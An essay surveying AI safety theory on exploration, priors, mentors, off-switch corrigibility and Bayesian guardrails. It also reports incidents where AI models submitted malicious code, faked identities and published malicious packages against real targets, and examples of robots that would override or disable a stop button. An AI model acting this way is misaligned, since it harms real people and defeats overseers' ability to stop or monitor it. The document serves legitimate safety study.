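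This works only if the hell hypothesis matches the agent's ordinary experience while it obeys. In *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a forum discussion of the result, a commenter objected to a simpler example because its hell hypothesis predicted the wrong rewards for obeying. An agent would soon notice the error and stop believing the hypothesis.

A dogmatic prior does little harm to the agent's forecasts. Mixing in hell with ε = 0.01 cuts the weight of each ordinary hypothesis by a factor of 101, which adds only 4.6 nats to the upper bound on the agent's extra log loss. AIXI still learns the true value of the policy it follows, but not the value of anything it never tries. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that an agent is right about the actions it avoids.

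Leike and Hutter describe the computer behind this prior as unnatural, but the problem is not specific to AIXI. They argue that almost any Bayesian agent is vulnerable if someone can choose its prior freely. One exception is an agent in a class of environments where every state can be reached from every other, provided the agent looks further ahead as time passes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to other classes of environments by giving each environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows a prescribed policy and punishes any departure from it.

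### When the first burst is fatal

The opposite error is to treat a real danger as negligible. The original valve bursts on one use in five if it is faulty and one in 1,000 if it is sound, but in this case the first burst destroys the robot. Each use without a burst multiplies the odds of "faulty" by about 0.8. A surviving robot has seen only such uses, so all its evidence suggests that the valve is safe.

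| Uses so far, all without a burst | Share of robots with faulty valves still running | Their probability of "faulty" | Actual chance of a burst on the next use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 20% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.33% | 20% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.11% | 20% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.012% | 20% |

The robots update correctly. If 100,000 robots start work and 1% have faulty valves, about 99,100 will survive ten uses. About 107 of the survivors, or 0.11%, will have faulty valves, which matches the probability they assign. But the other 893 robots with faulty valves will have been destroyed without warning.

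A robot in this position depends almost entirely on its prior. Suppose each use of the valve is worth 1 and a burst costs 500. With the right prior of 1%, the expected loss from the first use is about 1.5, so the robot leaves the valve alone. With a prior of one in a million, the expected loss is less than 0.001, so the robot uses the valve, and each use without a burst makes it more willing to use it again.

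In the earlier example, overcoming a prior of one in a million took an average of 16 uses, including about three bursts. Here the robot can see only one burst, because the first one destroys it. When a danger is fatal, its prior needs to be large enough to change the agent's decision before any evidence arrives. Other robots could learn from the wreckage, but only if someone collects and shares the records.

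Planning can make a system more likely to run into a danger that its model leaves out. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 163 works, notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. A planner might use a model to compare 1,000 ways of running the valve, and the model might be right about 999 of them. If the remaining plan seems best because the model has overlooked a burst, the planner will choose it. The review gives the hypothetical example of a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle. Its model predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and a delay leaves the robot too little time to stop.

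### Learning everything means trying everything

Exploration would correct both kinds of error if it were safe. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an agent cannot explore enough to guarantee eventual success in every environment and also stay safe in a dangerous one. The argument has five steps:

1. The agent is guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. "Optimal" means the best it can do from its current position, so even an agent caught in a trap can qualify.
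2. The real environment never offers a course of action that brings close to the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.
3. The agent must therefore try everything. In any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, it will carry out any computable plan, for any fixed number of steps, infinitely often.
4. In some situation that keeps recurring, one of these plans would destroy the agent with a probability of at least ε.
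5. The chance of surviving k separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows.

The third step concerns an agent that gives up on a plan after 50 failures. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one for the first 50 attempts, then gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st. The agent has no evidence against that environment. If it never makes a 51st attempt, its behaviour there will remain suboptimal forever, which contradicts the first premise.

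The agent can avoid destruction only if destruction stops being possible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that position incapacitated, because an agent with normal abilities in the real world usually has some means of destroying itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that are optimal only on average over time. They add that the existing agents with either optimality guarantee are destroyed or incapacitated even without the No Heaven assumption.

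Much of reinforcement learning avoids the dilemma by rejecting the fourth premise and assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This is reasonable for a video game that restarts, but not for a laboratory where a mistake with a pressurised valve could do permanent damage.

Rejecting the first premise seems more sensible. In the paper, a co-author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question. A Bayesian agent can likewise choose to leave a hypothesis untested.

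In one worked example, a safe action always earns 0.5. A second action earns either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent gives each possibility a 50% chance and values a reward one step later at 90% of a reward now. Trying the second action at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries the second action at step 100 and earns nothing, one more attempt is worth at most 0.455, so it stops for good, even if that action would have started earning 1 at step 5,000.

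Wei Dai, commenting on the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked why the conclusion wasn't simply to build Bayesian agents like this one. The paper's co-author replied that the simplest form of "parenting" would involve helping such an agent. A Bayesian agent needs this help because its caution depends on its prior. It will never explore if the prior is dogmatic, and it will use the faulty valve if the prior puts the danger at one in a million.

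Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, a trusted human or policy that can take control. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of handing over falls to zero. The proof assumes that Mentee's priors include both the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

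The mentor only needs to avoid danger, not recognise it. A technician might never run a valve at high pressure with a cold seal because the procedure never calls for it, and so never learn that the combination is dangerous. If the technician only vetoed the robot's proposals, they might allow that combination.

### Planning for the worst case

Mentee explores safely, but the rest of the time it maximises expected reward, so it can still run into a danger to which it assigns negligible probability. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this by changing how the agent plans. The agent ranks its hypotheses by current probability and takes them from the top until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those hypotheses.

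Suppose a robot assigns 99% probability to a valve being sound and 1% to it being faulty. With a threshold β of 0.95, the robot ignores the fault, because "sound" passes the threshold alone. With a β of 0.995, it also plans for a faulty valve. But if a mentor then used the valve four times without a burst, the probability of "faulty" would fall to 0.4%, and the robot would ignore the fault again. This kind of pessimism seems to have the same weakness as ordinary updating.

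Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem avoids the problem by using a different hypothesis, which resembles Leike and Hutter's hell. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as someone opening the valve at high pressure with a cold seal. The prior includes a twin of the true world that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Experience without E cannot favor the true world over the twin, because both predict it equally well. If the twin is on the agent's list, any plan that causes E immediately has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or, if every plan has a worst case of zero, asks the mentor.

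The agent also asks the mentor for help when the mentor seems likely to do better. It draws a world and a mentor policy at random from its current beliefs, and asks if that policy's value in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin. Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks goes to zero.

The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

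(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true world, and c is the weight of its twin as a fraction of w. If w is one in a million and c is one in 1,000, the agent can ignore at most 10⁻¹¹ of its total probability while keeping the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor take every action at first. If that raised w to one half, the agent could ignore up to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

The proof requires the prior to include the true hypothesis, because it relies on that hypothesis's weight seldom falling far. For example, the chance that the weight ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%, and until E happens the twin's weight stays in proportion to it. If a hypothesis is false, the evidence can drive its weight to zero, and its twin's weight with it. When w is zero, the bound is infinite, so it guarantees nothing.

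A strength of the theorem is that nobody has to define the catastrophe or recognise it when it happens. Some program must be able to detect E within the computing limits on the agent's hypotheses, but no one has to write that program. The agent can also do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between a good action and a poor one, the agent learns to choose the good one more than half the time. The main drawback is that the method is computationally tractable only for very simple sets of hypotheses.

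### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain a similar effect more simply, by changing the rewards the agent thinks possible. Actual rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, for a large L. Under this prior, an agent used to rewards near the top of the range has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose.

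The agent maximises expected discounted reward unless the value of its best plan is −1 or below, in which case a mentor chooses the next action. A reward s steps away counts γˢ times as much as one now, and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. If a plan has probability p of leading immediately to a reward of −L forever, its value is at most 1 − p(L + 1). This bound reaches −1 when p is 2/(L + 1), so the agent defers to the mentor if every available plan carries at least that much risk. If only some plans carry that much risk, the agent can avoid them without help.

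How often will it hand over unnecessarily? Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps with a value of −1 or below is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is again the prior weight of the true environment. The reason is closely related to the earlier limit on log loss. For the value to fall to −1, the agent must give negative rewards a probability of at least about 1/L, averaged over the future with nearer steps counting more. In reality no negative reward ever comes, so each such forecast is a mistake. The agent's total error of this kind cannot exceed ln(1/w)/(1 − γ), which limits how many times it can make the mistake.

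With γ = 0.99, so that the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead, the bound works out as follows:

| L | Risk of permanent disaster at which the agent hands over | Most hand-overs expected if w is 1 in 100 | Most hand-overs expected if w is 1 in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 999 | 0.2% | 460,000 | 1.4 million |
| 9,999 | 0.02% | 4.6 million | 14 million |
| 999,999 | 0.0002% | 460 million | 1.4 billion |

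A poor prior raises the bound relatively little, since reducing w from one in 100 to one in a million only triples it. Caution raises it much more, because the bound grows in proportion to L. 1.4 million steps is about 38 hours for an agent that acts ten times a second, and more than two and a half years for one that acts once a minute. These are upper limits, and a real agent might need far less help.

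A mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from its behaviour. At step t, if no mentor is in control, a takeover begins with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. The agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and the share of steps spent on mentor exploration falls towards zero, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, this schedule alone puts a mentor in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 26% around the billionth.

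The safety result concerns events that a computer program could recognise from the history of actions and observations. If K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, then the agent's own policy will never cause E before a mentor does. The agent has a universal prior, a version of the Solomonoff prior for agents that act. Some of the programs in it follow the world as observed until E first happens, then pay −L forever. A shorter description of E gives these programs more weight, so a smaller L is enough to make the agent avoid it.

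Each extra bit in the description of the catastrophe doubles the required L, and therefore the bound on hand-overs. Even if C were zero, a 20-bit description would need an L of about a million, as in the last row of the table. With a 40-bit description and a w of one in a million, the bound would be about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ steps, or nearly five million years at ten steps a second. Describing injury to a person through camera images would surely take more than 40 bits. The theorem is most convincing for dangers with very short descriptions.

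The protection weakens once a mentor has caused E. If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, the agent's own policy cannot cause any of the first 36 occurrences of E, but it might cause the 37th. This is sensible if E is harmless, but if E is dangerous and the mentors have been lucky, the agent may wrongly learn from them that E is safe.

The bound on hand-overs requires the true environment to have positive prior weight w. If w is zero, the bound is infinite and the agent might keep asking for help forever. The safety proof does not use w, which is an improvement on Cohen and Hutter's theorem, where a low w also weakens safety. It does require the prior to contain enough hypotheses in which novelty leads to disaster. The universal prior contains these automatically, but a neural network trained on ordinary valve records may contain none, and telling it that losses of −L are possible in principle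 would not necessarily make it predict them after an unfamiliar action.

Ebtekar and Cohen discuss several limitations. No computer can run the agent exactly, but they suggest that neural networks may approximate it, since recent work relates their success to a similar preference for simple explanations. The agent also cannot distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may refuse to achieve an excellent result that no mentor could achieve first. Safety depends on the mentors never causing the catastrophe, even when they take over in a situation that another policy created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor.

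### Abstention and cautious starting policies

More practical methods replace the universal prior with specific assumptions about the environment. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider an agent with no mentor. For each input, the agent can act on an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but risks an unlimited loss.

If one of two untested actions is wonderful and the other catastrophic, an agent with no further information can only guess. One approach is therefore to assume that acting is beneficial in the most familiar situation, and that expected reward changes at a limited rate as inputs become less familiar. Suppose running a valve at its normal pressure gives an expected reward of 0.5, which changes by at most 0.1 per bar. At 10 bar above normal, the worst possible expected reward is −0.5. The agent can tolerate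 that loss, so it can test the higher pressure to find out whether the reward is really that low.

The algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar case, and stops acting where it already has evidence of harm. When inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, its average shortfall from the best choices goes to zero. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of input features, so the guarantee is most useful when there are few features. If every input is far from the familiar case, no algorithm can have the same guarantee.

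The important assumption is that rewards don't change abruptly. If a valve is safe up to 12 bar and almost always bursts above that, a limit of 0.1 per bar on the change in reward is wrong, and we can infer little about 13 bar from results at 11.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) starts with a cautious policy instead of a safe option to do nothing. The policy might come from a simulator or old data. The paper's method, SOOPER, lets a learned policy explore. Before each action, it adds the safety cost accumulated so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then returning to the cautious policy. If the total would reach a fixed budget, the cautious policy takes over immediately.

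With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, SOOPER would accept an action with an expected future cost of 2 and an uncertainty penalty of 1, because the total would be 9. If the penalty were 3, the total would be 11 and SOOPER would switch to the cautious policy. It explores riskier actions only in simulation, using the learned world model. SOOPER was safer and performed better than the leading alternatives in standard benchmarks, and Wendl and colleagues also tested it on real hardware.

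They prove that, with high probability, the policy's expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, though accidents can still happen. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the true dynamics lie within the model's error bars for every state and action. It also requires known limits on how complex the dynamics are and how abruptly they can change. The error bars are a weak point in practice because, if they came from an ensemble, the uncertainty penalty could stay small for a danger that every member had missed, as ensemble disagreement did when Cao and Bansal's simulated car reached the slippery zone.

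*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses a model that predicts a set of possible next states for each action, without assigning them probabilities. The agent takes an action only if every state in the set is safe and offers another action that meets the same condition. Data collected in the zone where such actions exist shrink the sets, which lets the zone expand, until neither can improve further. In classic control tasks, the method reached this equilibrium within a few rounds without violating a safety constraint.

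This avoids the problem of near-zero priors, because an unlikely outcome in the set counts as much as a likely one, but excluded hypotheses remain a problem. The guarantee requires the true next state to be in the set for every state and action, and Yang, Zheng and Li consider safe exploration "almost impossible" with no prior knowledge of the environment. The equilibrium can also leave safe regions unexplored, much as the robot never tried high pressure because it believed its valve was weak.

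| Proposal | What the agent does when a plan seems too risky | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and Hutter | Chooses the best worst case or asks a mentor | The true world has positive prior weight and the mentor is safe |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Avoids the plan or hands over to a mentor | The prior includes disasters that follow novel events, and the mentors are safe |
| Liaw and Plaut | Abstains | Abstaining is safe and expected rewards change gradually |
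| Wendl and colleagues | Returns to a cautious policy | The cautious policy is safe and the true dynamics lie within the error bars |
| Yang and colleagues | Stays in the zone it can prove safe | The true outcome is always in the model's set |

The last three proposals are much closer to use on real machines, but they could all fail with the valve that bursts only at high pressure with a cold seal. Ordinary use gives no sign of the danger, and the agent cannot safely look for it. A laboratory can test cheap copies of the valve to destruction behind a blast wall and give the agent the results, but the tests will reveal the danger only if someone thinks to chill the seals.

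## Oversight when the agent or the overseer has ruled out the truth

People can stop an agent from taking an action that its model wrongly treats as safe, but only if the agent asks them first or obeys when they object. An agent that has ruled out the truth may see no reason to do either. If its overseers have also ruled out the truth, they will approve the action.

### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed an agent's reasons to defer in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action without knowing its value to a person, U. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off. A rational person who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], and

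E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where the right-hand side is the best the robot can do on its own. The left-hand side is larger whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative, so uncertainty about what people want gives it a reason to leave the off switch alone.

Suppose a laboratory robot is about to throw away a rack of old samples. Throwing them away is worth +10 if nobody needs them and −100 if someone does. The robot assigns probability p to someone still needing them. Asking first subtracts 1 because it interrupts someone, and the answer is always correct.

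- Acting without asking is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p.
- Asking is worth 10(1 − p) − 1, or 9 − 10p.

Asking is better than acting only if p is above 1%. When p is 5%, acting is worth 4.5 and asking is worth 8.5. When p is one in a million, asking prevents an expected loss of only 0.0001, so the robot starts throwing the samples away without asking.

Now somebody who needs the samples presses stop. The robot believes that people always press stop when the samples matter, and press it by mistake 5% of the time when they don't. The stop therefore multiplies the odds that the samples matter by 20, which raises p to 0.002%. Continuing still has an expected value of 9.998, compared with 0 for stopping, so the robot attributes the stop to human error and would override it if it could. It will comply only when p exceeds 1 in 11.

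| Prior probability that someone needs the samples | Probability after one stop | Independent stops before the robot complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7% | 12% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2 |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | It never complies |

Four presses by one person would count for less, because a single misunderstanding could explain them all. A robot with a prior of one in a million also has a reason to disable the button in advance. It expects to lose 0.5 on average from mistaken stops, so it would give up almost that much to prevent them.

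Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that human error weakens the robot's incentive to defer. The more mistakes the robot expects from people, the more uncertain it must be about U before it will defer to them.

### Is uncertainty enough?

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey objects that the robot's model may contain errors. The game is based on this wider framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. Carey gives examples where a programmer's mistake in specifying the possible reward functions removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the laboratory, the mistake might be a list of human preferences that covers tidiness and cost but not the need to keep samples. This puts the robot in the bottom row of the table. Carey argues for systems whose obedience requires fewer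 things to be correct, such as one small, verified module instead of an entire prior, though he also describes difficulties with simple ways of building them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a different objection on Arbital, called "the problem of fully updated deference". The robot defers because the person knows something it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from people, being told to stop gives it no new information, so it has no further reason to obey, even though it may still be uncertain. For example, if it assigns a 3% chance to someone needing the samples but believes the person nearby doesn't know whether anyone does, acting is worth 6.7 and asking first is worth 5.7.

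A robot that knows what people want should ignore a mistaken stop, so this does no harm when the robot's hypothesis class contains people's true preferences and the evidence can identify them. But a misspecified robot becomes just as certain as it settles on its pseudo-true hypothesis, and it cannot tell which case it is in. People's preferences also change, so the robot might never finish learning about them, but that helps only if its model allows for the changes that actually occur. Neither argument helps with an agent that has excluded the truth, and Carey's point about relying on fewer assumptions seems to me to grow stronger as agents become more confident.

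In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues show that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows every order literally. They also tested robots with the wrong list of features, meaning the aspects of an outcome that people might care about. Robots with superfluous features erred towards obedience, while those that lacked a feature disobeyed too readily and could do worse than if they had obeyed. Milli and colleagues suggest having a robot obey at first while it records what it would have done by itself. If its own choices often differ from its orders, that is a sign that its model leaves something out.

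*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber and colleagues, 2024) finds that a robot with a correct model may still not defer when it and the person have different information. Even if the person is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown because it knows something the person can't see. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less. So an overseer can't tell from disobedience alone whether a robot has excluded the truth or knows more than the overseer does.

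### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

A robot can look in people's corrections for evidence that its list of their possible preferences is incomplete. Andreea Bobu and colleagues studied this in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), using a robot arm that people could push while it moved. The usual method treats each push as evidence about which features on the robot's list the person cares about. If the person pushed for a reason that is not on the list, the robot learns something the person never meant.

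Suppose the arm is carrying a cup, and the robot considers two possible preferences, "keep it low" and "avoid the laptop". The person pushes the cup sideways to avoid a colleague, which also moves it slightly further from the laptop. In a common model of human behaviour, the probability of a push is proportional to exp(βr), where r is how well the push serves the person's preference and β is how reliably people choose the best push. Let r be 1 for the best push under each preference, 0.5 for the sideways push under "avoid the laptop", and 0 otherwise. With β fixed at 3, the sideways push has a probability of 17.5% under "avoid the laptop" and 4.5% under "keep it low", so the robot treats it as almost four-to-one evidence for "avoid the laptop".

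Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β as well. Here the best fit is β = 0, which makes all three pushes equally probable under both preferences, so they don't favor either one and the robot learns nothing false. A low estimate of β for every hypothesis indicates that none of them explains the correction. In a study with a real robot arm, estimating β reduced unintended learning.

The method protects the robot's beliefs, but oversight depends more on what the robot does next. With β = 0, the robot treats the push as noise, much as the sample-clearing robot dismissed a stop as a mistake. It would be safer for the robot to stop and ask when it can't explain a correction. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and colleagues, 2021) moves in this direction by having the person teach the missing feature, guiding the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak.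 *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to suggest features that would explain a person's demonstrations, then estimates how much each one matters. Such methods can add a preference that the designer forgot, but only if the person can make the correction in time.

### A guardrail that listens to cautious theories

People can put a separate program between the agent and the world instead of relying on the agent to ask. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe a guardrail that estimates the risk of each proposed action and blocks those above a limit. It does not need to know which theory of the world is true. They compare it to a committee of wise people in which one unidentified member has the correct theory. A majority vote could miss a danger that only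 this member sees. The highest estimate of harm on the committee cannot be lower than the correct member's estimate, but it may come from a member whose theory is far-fetched, so the guardrail also considers how plausible each theory is.

The simpler of their two methods multiplies each theory's current probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and selects the theory with the largest product. The original valve has a 1% prior probability of being faulty, and a faulty valve bursts on one use in five. The product is 0.002 for "faulty" and 0.00099 for "sound", so the guardrail selects "faulty" and reports a 20% risk. Averaging over both theories would give a risk of 0.3%.

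This method eventually stops underestimating the risk if the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, and the truth has positive prior weight. The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. Suppose technicians operate the valve by remote control. After four uses without a burst, the product for "sound" becomes the larger, and the guardrail's estimate drops to 0.1%. About 41% of faulty valves would survive four uses without bursting.

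The second method holds at all times and allows the observations to depend on each other. The guardrail ranks the theories by current probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory above it. It then reports the highest risk that any of these theories predicts. If w is the prior weight of the truth and

α < δw

then the true theory stays on the list forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and the guardrail never underestimates the risk while it does. The proof uses the result behind Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, that the weight of a true hypothesis seldom falls far below where it started.

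With w at 1% and α at 1 in 2,500, the failure probability should be no more than 4%. The guardrail keeps "faulty" on its list until the valve has gone 15 uses without a burst. Only 3.5% of faulty valves last that long, which is within the limit.

With a near-zero prior, this protection may require the guardrail to block nearly every action. If w is one in a million, 95% confidence requires α to be below 1 in 20 million. The guardrail must then account for every theory with more than about that much probability, including false ones in which harmless actions are disastrous.

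If w is zero, no positive α meets the condition. For example, suppose the true burst rate is 0.2 but a guardrail considers only rates of 0.001 and 0.01. Its highest possible estimate is 1%, so with a limit of 2% it will approve every use of the valve. Searching for the most cautious theory does not help when all the theories are too optimistic. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the guardrail's beliefs would then settle on the pseudo-true theory, but that theory may still be badly wrong about harm.

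Their experiment measures how much reward an agent loses to caution when the guardrail's hypotheses include the truth. The agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. The guardrail started with an equal prior on 1,024 possible rules for the rewards, one of them true, so 95% confidence would require α to be below about 1 in 20,000. Over 10,000 episodes per setting, an α near zero made the guardrail reject almost every action, with few deaths and little reward. An α near 1 allowed most actions and led to frequent deaths. With intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the averaged forecast, though sometimes with slightly more deaths and less reward. The experiment supports the idea that α controls a tradeoff between reward and safety, but it does not show that a good compromise exists, and it did not test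 a guardrail whose hypotheses exclude the truth.

The guardrail can also learn from a faulty record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records it. While the recording works, both make the same predictions, so their relative odds never change. If an agent tampers with the record, the data will favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough α, both theories probably remain on the list until the first failure, so the guardrail can block a first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

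Later work has made progress on parts of the problem. Bengio and colleagues asked whether anyone could limit excessive caution, and suggested learning from a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs gives such a limit for an agent with mentors, but the limit is very loose. In 2025 Bengio and others proposed "Scientist AI", a system with no goals of its own that would generate theories to explain data and could serve as a guardrail. Because it would generate theories as needed, nobody would have to list them all in advance, but any theory it never generated would still be missing. The original paper also leaves open how to correct for errors in a neural network's estimates, which an agent might learn to exploit.

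### Agents that think their situation is unreal

An agent can understand a danger and still cause harm if it thinks the people in danger are not real. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave several models a cybersecurity exercise with internet access switched on. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst result, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called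 the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character. This resembles Gemini 3's disbelief about its own situation. If disbelief caused the attack, convincing the model that the maintainer was real should have prevented it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in a replica with no internet connection. On long tasks, a model must work from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once there were about four clarifications, the model said more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16, it continued the attack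 in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25.

### Does telling a model change what it believes?

If the model's answers express the belief it acted on, it attacked while believing that the maintainer was real, so disbelief was not the cause. But it gave those answers to a separate question, so it may have worked out the truth when asked and relied on a different assumption during the task. Models in earlier experiments similarly gave inconsistent probabilities in separate conversations.

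Another of the institute's findings gives some support to the second reading. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, the model increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated, although no evidence justified the change, so the effect of telling it the truth apparently wore off.

Anthropic had already found a similar pattern in four incidents, which it assessed in September 2026. In one, Mythos 5 was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model therefore had good reason at first to think that everything it saw was simulated. It kept this view through hours of contrary evidence while it published a malicious software package. When the researchers showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, those copies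 judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment about only around 1% of them. The comparison is uneven because only the copies were asked the question, but such a large gap suggests that the surrounding context changed how the model read the evidence.

The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point in the incident, the stronger signs raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model carried on in about 45% of runs either way. When a single line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

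This last result makes it hard to dismiss disbelief entirely. A model that stops only when it is certain may be giving too little weight to harm. Suppose that finishing the task is worth g if the target is fake, and that attacking a real one costs h. An agent that maximises expected value will attack if its probability that the target is real is below

g / (g + h)

With g at 10 and h at 100, as in the example of the robot and the samples, the agent stops once the probability that the target is real reaches 9%. If h is only 1, it continues until that probability reaches 91%. An agent that assigns a moderate probability to the target being real but cares little about harm can therefore behave the same way as one that strongly disbelieves the target is real, and an experimenter who sees only the attack rate cannot tell them apart.

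Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that Mythos 5 made about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured "simulated". For example, the model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Here the model misjudged a likelihood, so a low prior on reality cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped the model finish tasks, though they acknowledge that their evidence for that cause is indirect.

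A model may also be less likely to stop when it is already partway through a course of action. Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped only 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. This could also explain the institute's result, since its replays began just as the model was about to submit the malicious code.

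The evidence therefore counts against the explanation that the model simply disbelieved the truth and would have behaved well if someone had told it. It does not show that the model knowingly attacked a real person. Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, and regretted inferring so much from the model's stated beliefs. In another of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. It was much less likely to proceed when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Opus 4.7 had neglected the possibility that it lacked permission, so telling it that the company was real would not have corrected its mistake.

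### What an agent's doubts do to test results

An agent's false belief can spread to its overseer. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Other safeguards, which screen for cyberattacks or block dangerous actions as they happen, would have caught it. A monitor should give a model's statement that "this is simulated" only as much weight as the model's record justifies. If the model is about as likely to say so in a real environment as in a simulated one, the statement is essentially no evidence that the environment is simulated.

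Testers face a similar problem when a model behaves badly in a simulation and correctly says that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues advise them to count the behaviour as important evidence, even if the model would have been more careful in reality, because models also believe they are in a simulation when they are not. They cite an OpenAI estimate that one of its models expressed this belief in 0.76% of its internal use. If a model mistakenly believed this at the same rate, and attacked in 60% of the tasks where it did so and in no others, it would attack in about 4,600 of every million comparable real tasks.

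The 60% in this calculation comes from a larger test by the institute, with 100 simulated scenarios, and is the share of runs in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32% of runs, and the six other models did so in between 0 and 8%. Astra correctly said in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its rate in a real environment could be very different.

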